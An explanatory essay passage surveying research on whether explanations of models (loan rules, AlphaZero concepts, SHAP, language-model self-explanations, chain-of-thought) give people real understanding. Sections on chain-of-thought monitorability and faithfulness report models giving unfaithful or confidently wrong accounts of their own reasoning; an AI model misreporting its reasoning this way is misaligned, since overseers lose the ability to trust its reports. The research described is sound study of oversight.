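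Ai and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and there is good reason for caution because they divided people by a single question and had fewer than 20 per group on average. When they divided the groups further by reading time, the expert explanations helped slow readers with lists, and helped quick readers with pipes but only on the harder questions. This pattern could reflect a real benefit that varies or chance results in small groups.

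Language models had nonetheless rated the automated explanations above the researchers' own templates, including those from the Island Game and the sorting experiment. Ai and colleagues think the judges rewarded detail and did not penalise explanations more complicated than the task. The models they used date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones might write better explanations, but a higher rating from another model would not be enough to show that they do.

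### Chess concepts without rules

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach chess players new concepts from AlphaZero, a program whose neural network contains no written rules. AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself and had become stronger than any human.

They looked for concepts in the numbers AlphaZero's network calculates when it evaluates a position. They represented each concept as a direction in the space of these numbers, and used the program's search through possible moves to find directions connected with a plan. They kept a concept only if it contained information absent from human games and another AI system could learn it from examples and use it to choose moves. The concepts that passed both tests had no names.

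Four leading grandmasters, including former world champions, studied positions that illustrated the concepts, together with the moves AlphaZero chose in them. The grandmasters had to work out for themselves what the examples had in common. In one position, most players would take a pawn or piece with the rook and continue attacking on the kingside. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to begin moving its pieces to the other side of the board.

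All four grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves after this training than before it, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans behind them. This is encouraging, because few people are harder to teach something new about chess. But they may have improved simply by practicing this type of puzzle. To measure the effect of seeing AlphaZero's moves, the researchers would have to compare them with equally strong players who spent the same time on similar positions without seeing those moves.

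The score also counted agreement with AlphaZero, so it shows that the grandmasters became better at predicting the program. If AlphaZero's moves were the best ones, the grandmasters also became better at finding good moves in such positions. The score does not measure whether they would win more games.

### Does better performance show understanding of the model?

A positive explanatory effect means that people do a task better after studying an explanation of a model. This improvement is a good reason to use the explanation to train loan officers or chess players, but it doesn't establish that the people who studied it understand the model.

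A false explanation can improve performance. Suppose that trainees who study only past loan decisions get 70% of cases right. Other trainees are told, falsely, that any three of the four conditions are enough, a rule that gives the correct decision for 87.5% of the kinds of applicant. The explanatory effect is 17.5 percentage points, although these trainees are wrong about how the lender decides.

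The effect also depends heavily on the teaching. People sorted better when they learned merging first, whether or not they saw the machine's rules. In the circuit trial, the experts and the language models explained the same learned strategy, so if the experts' explanations really did work better, it was because of how they presented the strategy. A failed explanation is therefore weak evidence that people can't understand a model, since a better teacher might succeed.

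People can also understand a model completely and gain nothing. An adult who already plays noughts and crosses well may understand all of MIPlain's rules without improving. If the model is bad, understanding it may lower people's scores. For example, a model might approve everyone with an income and refuse everyone else. All its decisions would be easy to predict, but they would match the lender's real policy for only 11 of the 16 kinds of applicant, or 69%. Trainees who followed it would do slightly worse than those who scored 70% using past decisions alone.

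Researchers could separate these abilities by using a model with known mistakes and asking people both what the model will decide about an applicant and what the right decision is. Someone who understands both the model and the lender's policy would give different answers to the two questions for the five kinds of applicant that the income model gets wrong. If people had only become better at lending, they would answer both questions with the right decision. The experiments with learned rules could not separate the abilities because their rules were correct, so the two questions always had the same answer.

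## What philosophers and psychologists count as understanding

Suppose three trainees study the original loan rule. Tabitha memorises a table of the decisions for all 16 kinds of applicant. Trevor learns the decision tree by heart. Paula notices that an applicant needs one complete pair, either income and credit history or a guarantor and collateral. All three can give the lender's decision on any applicant, so they would all get full marks on a simulation test.

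Philosophers widely agree that someone can memorise a correct explanation without understanding it, but they disagree about what is missing. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) makes a similar point about simulation, that a person may reproduce every step of a transparent process without understanding it. Anyone can watch an object fall, but how well they understand its fall depends on how much physics they know. The table, the tree and the pairs always give the same decisions, but Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, point out that a person who understands one form of something may not understand an equivalent form. For example, a reader may understand an English sentence but not its translation.

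### Seeing consequences without calculating

Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, argues in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* that scientists need theories they find intelligible. By his main criterion, a theory T is intelligible to scientists if they can "recognize the qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations". For example, someone who pictures a gas as moving particles can see that squeezing it into a smaller container will raise the pressure.

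De Regt was writing about scientific theories, but the same criterion can apply to a model's reader. The researchers who invented the three-bathroom apartment recognised such a consequence when they saw that their price model would overvalue it. A participant who correctly worked out the price the model would give showed only that she could do the calculation.

Paula meets the criterion easily. She can see that nobody who meets only one condition gets a loan, and that an applicant who meets both conditions in one pair gets the loan regardless of the other pair. Tabitha would have to compare rows of her table to discover this, and Trevor would have to compare paths. But de Regt offers his criterion as only one way for a theory to be intelligible, so it doesn't prove that Tabitha and Trevor lack understanding.

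The criterion also depends on the reader's skills. De Regt and Dieks (2003) say in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* that whether a theory is intelligible depends on the context and can change over time. In his book, de Regt argues from the history of physics that being able to visualise a theory has helped scientists in some periods but not in others. If he is right, we shouldn't expect any one form of model to be intelligible to everybody.

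### Abilities to give and extend an explanation

The philosopher Alison Hills treats understanding why something happened as a set of abilities. A person who understands why the lender approved an applicant can follow an explanation of the decision, put it in her own words and work out the decision from the reasons, and can do the same for similar cases. Hills thinks understanding takes more than a correct belief about the reason, because the person must grasp how the reason and the decision are connected.

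Trevor has some of these abilities. He can follow the path of the applicant who lacks only a credit history and correctly say that she would still get the loan without an income. But if she asks why the lender approved her, he will recite a path that starts with her income, even though her income made no difference. Tabitha can only tell her that the table has "approve" in her row.

Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable, have adapted this approach. One account sorts the abilities into six groups:

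- *recognising* what an output or other piece of information stands for
- *assessing* whether it is adequate
- *predicting* what the system will do
- *intervening* on the system or its inputs to achieve a goal
- *explaining* how the system works or why it produced an output
- *designing* a system by specifying its parts and how they work together

The later abilities tend to be harder to acquire, but a person can have one without all the earlier ones. An engineer may be able to explain exactly how a program came to refuse a loan but know too little about lending to judge whether it should have. Training a neural network doesn't count as designing it in this sense, because the person who trains it doesn't specify how it works.

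The list helps identify what a particular person needs. A refused applicant needs to intervene by changing something about her application. An auditor who checks the lender for discrimination needs to assess its past decisions and predict whether future ones will follow the same pattern. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, 2023) draws a simpler distinction between comprehension, which is knowing that something is the case, and "enabledness", which is knowing how to do or decide something. Both range from shallow to deep.

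*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* suggests, as a rough measure, that people understand a phenomenon better if their correct predictions about it are more precise and cover a wider range of circumstances, other things being equal. It treats this as only one criterion, because a person may predict an object's behaviour well without being able to put that knowledge into words.

Maya Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, objects that such abilities are more plausibly a result of interpretability than interpretability itself. Someone who can no longer speak may still understand a rule perfectly. *Understanding not know how* accepts that abilities are part of understanding why something is so, but argues that they are the cognitive abilities involved in ordinary knowledge, not practical skills. Whether abilities are understanding itself or only signs of it, someone testing how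 well people understand a model has to judge by what those people can do.

### Verbatim detail and gist

*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), relies on fuzzy-trace theory, according to which people store information in more than one form at once. A verbatim representation preserves the exact details, and a gist preserves the meaning. People prefer to decide using the least precise form that still lets them make the distinction they need.

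Broniatowski distinguishes an explanation, which is a verbatim account of how a model reached its output, from an interpretation, which gives the gist. Suppose a program advises a doctor not to prescribe antibiotics for a sore throat. The explanation would list the patient's symptoms, the weight each is multiplied by and the resulting 5–10% chance of a bacterial infection. The interpretation would be that antibiotics almost certainly won't help, may have unpleasant side effects and could harm other people by encouraging resistance. An experienced doctor might still prescribe antibiotics to an especially vulnerable patient as a precaution.

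Understanding the gist of a result can take more knowledge than understanding its details. Broniatowski imagines several programs that classify online accounts as malicious or harmless, with equal numbers of each. One program is right 52.4% of the time and another 26.7%. A novice would prefer the first, but an expert would see that it is little better than a coin toss, and that reversing the second program's answers would make them right 73.3% of the time. Every account that a third program classifies as malicious is malicious. The novice may be impressed, but the expert suspects that the program catches only a few obvious cases.

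Tabitha and Trevor have verbatim knowledge of the loan rule, and Paula has the gist. But a trainee could wrongly sum up the rule as "any three of the four", which is also short and memorable. Broniatowski expects a good gist to come from expertise, which beginners lack. Most of his evidence comes from general research on how people read and make decisions, not from tests of people reading machine learning models.

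### What happens when the lender adds a condition

The trainees all know the 16 original decisions, so any difference in how well they understand the rule should appear when the rule changes. Suppose the lender announces that applicants who qualify through their own income and credit history must now also have held their job for at least a year. There are now 32 kinds of applicant.

One applicant meets all four of the original conditions but started her job last month. Paula sees that the applicant's income and credit history are no longer enough, but that a guarantor and collateral still are, so the lender will approve her. Trevor remembers that the applicant's path ended in approval after the test for credit history. He is likely to add a test for the job there and refuse anyone who fails it. To be correct, he would have to send those who fail to another copy of the tests for guarantor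 and collateral, which would increase his tree from six tests to nine. Tabitha knows that the lender would previously have approved this applicant, but not whether the approval depended on her income and credit history.

Tabitha could find out by looking up the same applicant without those two conditions. With enough of these comparisons, she would discover the pairs. Her table contains all the information that Paula used, but she doesn't know how the rows are connected.

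If Trevor makes this mistake, he will be wrong about only 1 of the 32 kinds of applicant. A test of ten kinds chosen at random would miss that one about seven times in ten, so a researcher who wanted to distinguish Trevor from Paula would have to choose the questions carefully.

The wording of the announcement also matters. The lender could describe the same change by saying that income now counts only if the applicant has held her job for a year. Tabitha could then treat the new employee as someone without an income, look up that row and get all 32 decisions right without understanding the rule any better.

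By all three accounts, Paula understands the rule best, but even she can't answer some questions. If the lender says only that it will start to consider savings, she can't tell from the pairs whether savings will replace one of the conditions or be enough on their own. To make a sensible guess, she would need to know why the lender wanted the pairs.

### Must an explanation be true?

Paula's summary of the original rule is exactly right, but explanations of large models are often only approximate. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), the more traditional view is that only true explanations can provide understanding. De Regt, in *Scientific understanding*, points out that scientists often gain understanding from theories and models that are highly unrealistic or even fictional. The ideal gas model, for instance, treats molecules as points that don't attract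 each other. If understanding requires truth, scientists may understand much less than they think. De Regt prefers to give up the requirement.

Will Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends approximate explanations of black boxes by comparing them to the idealised models that scientists use. LIME's small linear models, for example, give a false account of a neural network if taken literally. Such explanations can still provide understanding if they leave out or distort details to bring out the pattern that matters.

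Rudin objects that an approximate explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the person relying on it may not know where. As Broniatowski puts her point, even if an explanation is accurate near one case, people don't know how far its accuracy extends or whether it fails gradually or suddenly. He describes a classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf. LIME showed that the classifier had relied on the snow in the background. This could help an engineer fix the classifier, but it doesn't show whether the classifier would correctly identify animals in pictures without snow.

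Suppose that the lender's program also rejects any application with an invalid postcode. "Either complete pair is enough" is then a false explanation of the loan rule, but an applicant who knows her own postcode loses nothing by believing it. "An applicant needs at least three conditions" is also false, and believing it could lead someone who has only an income and a credit history to look for a guarantor she doesn't need. Fleisher's defence works for the first explanation but not the second because of what the applicant wants to know.

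To tell the two apart, someone has to compare the explanation with the model. Physicists have compared the ideal gas model with real gases, and know that it becomes inaccurate at high pressures and low temperatures. An explanation of a black box deserves the same trust only if someone has established where it is inaccurate, and a person who receives a single LIME explanation usually doesn't know this.

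Dropping the requirement of truth altogether would also admit too many explanations. De Regt requires explanations to fit the evidence and to be consistent, but a reviewer of *Understanding Scientific Understanding* objects that a just-so story invented to fit the facts seems to meet these requirements. Someone might explain the pneumonia model's low risk for patients with asthma by saying that their lungs are used to hardship. This story fits the data and is easy to reason with, but relying on it could kill patients.

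### Understanding the model and understanding the world

The story about hardened lungs is a mistake about the patients, not the model. A doctor could know exactly how the model calculated a lower risk for patients with asthma and still have to look at hospital care to find out why they died less often.

Emily Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that people can understand the world through a model whose workings they can't see. In her view, this understanding is limited mainly by a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than by the model's complexity. She contrasts a network that identifies skin cancer from photographs with one that predicts people's sexual orientation from their faces. Medical research connects the appearance of a mole with whether it is cancerous. There is no comparable evidence connecting faces with sexual orientation,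 so even accurate predictions would not show whether they depended on anatomy or on how people chose to present themselves.

Sullivan's argument explains why being able to read the pneumonia model was not enough for the doctor. But an opaque model may still not show a scientist what she most wants to know. A dermatologist who learns that a network is accurate, and that skin cancers look different from harmless moles, has not learned which differences the network relies on. If the network relied on a sign of cancer that doctors had missed, she would need some understanding of the network to identify that sign.

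Most methods for explaining AI aim at understanding the model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* suggests that there may be different kinds of understanding even within this aim. An explanation of a single prediction helps someone understand why the model made it, while a simpler model that imitates the original helps them understand the whole model. People can also have a functional understanding, based only on how outputs vary with inputs, which may be enough for most users in many situations. Tabitha already has a functional understanding of the loan rule.

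### Explaining, interpreting and doing without either

Erasmus and colleagues argue that neural networks are already explainable. In one traditional account, explaining an event means deducing it from a law and some facts. They apply this account to an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density and matched experts' assessments 90% of the time in a clinic. A person could explain one of its answers by deducing it from the pixel values, all the weights and connections, and the rule that the network picks the most probable category. A larger network would need a longer explanation, but the deduction would be just as valid.

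As the explanation gets longer, people understand it less well. Erasmus and colleagues therefore define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. One way to do this is to cover fewer cases. If a network outputs the absolute value of a number, which is its size without any minus sign, an explanation limited to positive numbers is just that the output equals the input. Another way is to approximate the original explanation, and a third is to translate it into an equivalent form, as Paula could do for Trevor by replacing his tree with the two pairs.

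Some philosophers think that an explanation has to suit its audience, and would deny that millions of weights explain anything to a patient. Erasmus and colleagues reply that people can explain things they don't understand, and that a bad explanation is still an explanation. The dispute is partly about what the word "explanation" means, but the distinction between explaining and understanding is still worth keeping, because testing whether an account of a model is correct is different from testing whether a patient can follow it. For Erasmus and colleagues, interpreting an explanation produces another explanation, whereas for Broniatowski an interpretation tells people what an output means for their decision.

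Krishnan doubts that people usually need interpretability. She argues that they want it as a means to other ends, such as preventing discrimination or knowing whether to trust a prediction, and that there are often other ways to achieve these. For example, a regulator could test a lender's model for sex discrimination without understanding it, by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and comparing the decisions. She also thinks that the search for a definition of interpretability makes people overlook such solutions.

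Erasmus and colleagues find it plausible that other solutions exist, but reply that this is no reason to stop defining interpretability, especially when researchers keep confusing it with explanation and understanding. Defenders of the abilities-based account add that different goals often require the same ability, so describing it separately is useful. Another problem is that tests such as the regulator's cover only the questions somebody has thought to ask. A doctor who can read the pneumonia model may notice that it handles asthma strangely without having suspected a problem. Krishnan's argument is much stronger when people already know exactly what they are worried about.

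### When people only feel that they understand

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people overestimated how well they understood everyday objects, such as zips and flush toilets. After trying to explain how the objects worked, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

Chromik and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people without technical training who used explanations from a method called SHAP. SHAP takes the difference between a model's output for one case and its average output, and divides it among the inputs. In a supervised study with 40 people and an online study with 107, participants used explanations of individual predictions to work out how a model behaved in general. After the researchers examined their understanding,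 participants thought they understood the model less well than before.

The loan rule shows how accurate explanations of this kind can mislead. Suppose all 16 kinds of applicant are equally common. The lender approves 7 of them, or 43.75%. For an applicant who meets all four conditions, SHAP divides the remaining 56.25 percentage points among the conditions, and each gets about 14 because they have equivalent roles in the rule. The applicant would still get the loan if she lost her income and credit history, but not if she lost her income and collateral. Someone who saw four equal numbers could easily conclude that losing any two conditions would have the same effect.

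A difficult test might make anyone feel less sure, so a drop in people's ratings doesn't prove that they were overconfident before. But experts have also misunderstood such tools. Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed another 197. The data scientists used SHAP and a tool for generalised additive models, which are readable because each input has its own curve. They trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the graphs showed. The study doesn't show how they would have done with better training.

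Trevor may feel as sure as Paula that he understands the loan rule, just as the experts who judged robot specifications were nearly as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. A researcher who asked Trevor and Paula to rate their understanding might find no difference. The researcher would learn much more by asking each of them about the new employee who has a guarantor and collateral, and then asking why.

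## Whether explanations in plain language help people predict language models

Users can ask a language model (a neural network trained to produce text) to explain its answer in ordinary prose, which they can read without knowing what a coefficient or a temporal operator is. If reading an explanation were enough to understand the model, readers should be able to predict how it would answer similar questions. In a study from January 2026, explanations made people much more confident in their predictions but only slightly more accurate. Language models standing in for human readers improved more, though partly because of how the researchers scored them.

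### Asking the model a related question

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) adapted counterfactual simulation to explanations in free-form prose. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predicts the model's answers to related questions. The researchers ask the model the same questions and compare its answers with the reader's predictions.

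Suppose a model says that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. The model is then asked whether sparrows, penguins, ostriches and bats can fly. A reader of the explanation would expect it to say "yes" for the first three. The explanation doesn't cover bats, which aren't birds, so that question doesn't count. If the model says "yes" for sparrows but "no" for penguins and ostriches, the reader has predicted one of the three answers correctly.

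Chen and colleagues call this fraction the explanation's precision:

precision = correct predictions ÷ questions for which the explanation implies an answer

A model could get perfect precision by explaining almost nothing. "Eagles can fly" would let the reader predict very few other answers, all of them about eagles. So the researchers also measure generality, which is higher when the questions that a reader can answer differ more from each other:

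generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those questions

One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of words they share by the total number of distinct words they contain, ignoring common words such as "can". The questions about sparrows and penguins share one word, "fly", and contain three distinct words, so their similarity is 1/3. The other two pairs also have a similarity of 1/3, so the generality is 2/3.

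Precision depends on the model's answers, not on what is true. If the model had answered that penguins and ostriches can fly, its false explanation would have had perfect precision. A true explanation can also be imprecise. When asked whether it was hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. Chen and colleagues considered this explanation coherent and factually correct, but when they asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, GPT-4 answered no.

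The main test used yes-or-no questions that require several facts, such as whether a monkey would outlive a human. GPT-3.5's explanations had a precision of about 77%, and GPT-4's had 81% to 84%. When a model had to justify the answer it had rejected, on questions it normally got right, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the test can detect a bad explanation.

Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well readers could predict the models' answers with no explanation. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, so a reader who predicted the true answers to the related questions might have scored almost as well without the explanations.

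### Plausible explanations

People also rated how plausible each explanation was, judging whether it was factually correct and logically coherent. Chen and colleagues compared four explanations of each answer, from two models and two methods, and found almost no correlation (0.012) between plausibility and precision.

Different people's ratings of the same explanations correlated at 0.388, so the ratings were not just noise. But each precision score depended on few questions, which could have hidden a modest relation between ratings and precision. Even so, the result suggests that developers who train models on people's ratings may get explanations that people like more but that don't help anybody predict the model. Training on language models' ratings may not help either, since in the circuit trial the models gave higher ratings to explanations from which people learned nothing measurable.

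### What explanations added for human readers

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, included the missing baseline. They used the same kind of yes-or-no question and recruited 28 students, most of whom used language models often. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, the students first predicted GPT-4's answers to related questions without an explanation, then predicted again after seeing GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

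One original question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 said no. The related question was whether they could if somebody modified them to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. In explaining its first answer, GPT-4 mentioned the dimensions and weight of bowling pins, but also that Oscars are awards for acting and that the game would probably damage them. The modification should change the answer if the dimensions were decisive, but not if the purpose was. Although the explanation is clear, readers can't tell from it which reason mattered.

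Hong and Roth wrote the related questions in seven ways, with 100 predictions for each before and after the explanation.

| How the related question was made | Right without explanation | Right with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Changing an assumption, as with the Oscars | 36% | 40% |
| Adding relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
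| Replacing a term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Strengthening or weakening a word such as "all" | 82% | 84% |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain was about 15 more correct answers out of 700, which could easily be chance. Some of it may also come from people seeing each question twice. On the questions written by language models, people did no better with explanations. Their average confidence still rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

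The students had to guess even when they had no idea, whereas the scores of Chen and colleagues' readers left out questions whose answers the readers thought they couldn't predict. This difference helps explain why the students did so much worse.

The students' written reasons suggest that explanations helped when they stated a general criterion and the related question was about that criterion, but not when the question changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned. Explanations also misled some students. One student read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some other workers and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth found that a persuasive detail had changed a correct prediction to a wrong one in this case and others.

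Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict a model's behaviour, though modestly and unevenly. Their figures for people are too small to establish this. The figures also concern GPT-4, a model from 2023, and newer models may explain themselves better.

### Language models as readers

Human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers often ask another language model to make the predictions. Hong and Roth also did this and got very different results. Explanations raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5's predictions by about 30 percentage points and that of GPT-4.1, a stronger model, by about 15.

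However, these automated readers were allowed to say that they couldn't predict the answer, and Hong and Roth counted each such response as a mistake. In one typical comparison, GPT-4.1 made a prediction for 59% of the questions without explanations and for 80% with them. Its overall score rose from 49% to 69%, but its accuracy on the questions it predicted rose only from 83% to 87%. Most of the gain came from making more predictions, since the score would have risen to 66% even if that accuracy had stayed at 83%.

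The students could not decline to answer. A fairer comparison would give the automated reader half a point each time it declined, which is the average score for random guessing. Its score would then have risen from about 69% to 79%. That improvement is still larger than the students', but half the size of the reported one.

The evidence conflicts on whether automated readers behave like people. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human readers about as well as the human readers agreed with each other. In Hong and Roth's study, the automated readers made the same yes-or-no prediction as the students in only 57% to 60% of cases, and a coin toss would have matched the students in 50%.

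An automated reader may also do well without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with classifiers, models that sort texts into categories, such as film reviews into positive and negative or short biographies by occupation. A language model had to predict the classifier's choice. As in Hase and Bansal's tests, the classifier was wrong on half the cases, so a language model that gave the true answers would score only 50%.

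On several sets of texts, the automated readers scored above 70% when given only the task and the names of the categories, without explanations or examples of the classifier's decisions. To score 70%, a reader that matched all the classifier's correct decisions would also have to match 40% of its mistakes. Presumably both systems misclassify many of the same texts.

Adding explanations usually changed the predictions very little, even when the explanations differed greatly in quality. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "D.D.S.", a dental degree. Another gave academic words such as "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against "dentist". The average score was 71.2% with either method.

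Researchers have tried to prevent this shortcut by replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 0". The reader then has to work out what each label means from the examples and explanations. But Poché and colleagues found that this favours explanations that reveal the names. The highest scores went to an explanation that linked "Class 0" with "surgeon" without showing how the classifier recognised surgeons.

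A high score from an automated reader may mean only that the reader and the model have learned the same things. Subtracting the reader's score without explanations corrects for this, but a small difference can then mean either that the explanation was useless or that the reader didn't use it. Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the model's mistakes, using several automated readers and checking how well an explanation scores if it only reveals the labels. They don't claim that the readers never used the explanations, which helped most clearly when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

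*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tells its automated readers not to assume that the model will answer correctly, but this warning may not be enough. When Poché and colleagues told their readers to imitate the classifier, scores generally fell. They tested explanations of classifiers, though, so their results don't show how often readers ignore a language model's account of its own answer.

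### Which sentence mattered?

Many language models now write a chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning, before the final answer. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference in precision between chains of thought and explanations written after the answer, and Hong and Roth found no clear difference in gains. One might expect a chain of thought to offer a better view of the model, because the model can use it to reach its answer.

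In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentences in a chain of thought affect a later one. They had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, write out their reasoning for 15 school arithmetic problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model write the later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. The models always chose the most likely next word, so the changes weren't due to random variation.

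In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to find the total distance. The later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Readers had to choose which of four earlier sentences would change it if deleted:

- A remark that James is doing sprints
- A restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- A remark about first understanding the components

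The correct answer is the third sentence. Without it, the model began by discussing what it should find first. Many readers would instead pick the restatement, because it contains the number.

Levy and colleagues gave 50 such questions to 80 people with university degrees. The participants also saw how the later sentence would begin after the deletion. They spent an average of 52 seconds on each question and got 29% right, when guessing would have given 25%. The best participant got 48%. Neither a scientific background nor experience with AI made a significant difference, and people who took longer over a question were no more likely to get it right. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, the most popular answer was right only 40% of the time.

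Accuracy was 38% for DeepSeek-R1's text and 21% for Qwen3's. The Qwen3 score was below chance, which suggests that people tended to choose sentences that seemed important but weren't.

The experiment shows that people are bad at predicting what happens when a sentence is deleted, not that they misunderstood the arithmetic. The original problem also says that each sprint is 60 metres, so the model could still find the number without the restatement. Deleting one sentence at a time will miss any information that the text contains twice.

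The models also solved all these problems easily, so they may not have needed the written reasoning. People might do better with text that a model needs in order to reach its answer.

### Legible text and complete text

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two properties of a chain of thought. The chain is legible if the person who asked the question can follow it, and it has coverage if it contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same answer.

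Suppose a language model decides on loans and approves an applicant who has only an income and a credit history. The explanation "She seems reliable, so approve" is easy to read but leaves out almost all the reasoning. The explanation "Income and credit history make a complete pair, and one pair is enough, so approve" includes all the reasoning needed for the decision. If the model wrote this second explanation in Chinese for a reader who had asked in English, it would still cover the reasoning but would no longer be legible to that reader.

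Emmons and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, score legibility and coverage from 0 to 4. They included only correct answers to problems difficult enough that the model being tested was likely to need its written reasoning. Five models averaged between 97% and 99.9% of the maximum score for legibility, and between 95% and 99.4% for coverage.

Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 were among the five, although the Qwen3 model was larger than the one Levy and colleagues used. So people's accuracy was close to chance when they judged how sentences depended on each other in text from two model families that score almost perfectly for legibility. Both results can be true, because Emmons and colleagues' scores don't measure whether a reader knows what the model did with the text. The tasks also differed, and people might rate the text as less legible than Gemini did.

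Complete reasoning for one answer also doesn't let a reader predict others. The text about income and credit history fully justifies approving this applicant, but it doesn't list the other pairs of conditions that would justify approval. A reader therefore couldn't tell whether the model would approve someone who had only a guarantor and collateral.

### Evidence on faithfulness

A chain of thought could be legible and complete without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. Emmons and colleagues distinguish legibility and completeness from faithfulness, which they say nobody can measure directly because researchers can't yet interpret a model's internal calculations as a process of reasoning. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence.

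Indirect tests have given mixed results. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that the faithfulness of models' explanations of their own answers depended heavily on the model and the task, and concluded that people can't generally trust these explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) agrees that their faithfulness is questionable, but argues that the existing tests don't suit them. A language model may give different answers and explanations to the same question, so one mismatch doesn't prove an explanation unfaithful. Asking for an explanation can also make the model's answers less accurate.

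### Incomplete explanations that still help

An incomplete explanation can still be useful. Suppose a lender using the original loan rule refuses an applicant who has an income and a guarantor, and tells her that she lacked collateral. This explanation leaves out that a credit history would also have been enough, but it lets her predict correctly that she would get the loan with collateral.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) make this argument for language models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions based on records from seven public data sets, which covered heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, moral dilemmas and the results of a bank's marketing. For example, a model might get a patient's age, symptoms and test results, and say whether the patient had heart disease. Five other language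 models then predicted the first model's answer for a record that differed in at most two details, first without its explanation and then with it.

Explanations from all 18 models helped, raising accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues also calculated how much of the possible improvement this represents:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

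If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. The 18 models' scores ranged from 11% to 37%. The average was highest for diabetes, at 43%, and lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6%.

Most of this benefit came from reading any good argument for the model's answer, whether or not the model wrote it. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the normalised gain fell only from 36% to 32% for the GPT-5 models and from 35% to 33% for the Gemma 3 models. The model's own explanation was consistently better, which suggests that it contained some information the other model didn't have.

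Explanations that help on average can still fail badly in some cases. After reading the explanation, all five automated readers were wrong on 5% to 15% of the predictions, depending on the model. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A reader who relied on the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue.

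These results apply to yes-or-no judgments about short, structured records. All the readers were language models, so the study did not test whether people would gain as much. Mayne and colleagues say extending the method to free-form answers is an open problem.

*Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) looked at a less tidy setting, in which models had to explain unusual behaviour or mistakes in response to open-ended prompts. It reports that explanations from two models, one small and one very large, did not help any of five automated readers. After training to explain themselves better, the models made confident, specific claims about what would have changed their behaviour. These claims helped the weaker readers but made the stronger ones less accurate, because they were often wrong.

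## Whether descriptions of a network's inner workings amount to understanding

Researchers who don't trust a language model's account of itself can examine its calculations instead. In mechanistic interpretability, they use a network's weights and intermediate results to try to work out what procedure it has learned. This usually produces labels and diagrams, which can be as easy to read as the loan rule. For example, a diagram might show "Dallas" leading to "Texas" and "Texas" leading to "Austin". Someone who can read the diagram may still be unable to predict anything about the network's behaviour.

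A label describes a feature, which is a quantity inside the network that seems to track something people have a name for, such as Texas or an opening quotation mark. A feature could be the activity of a single neuron, one of the network's individual units, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, possibly because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore often train a second network to re-express the neurons' activity as a much larger set of features, with only a few active at a time. A circuit is a set of neurons or features and the connections through which they produce an output.

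### Scoring a label by what it predicts

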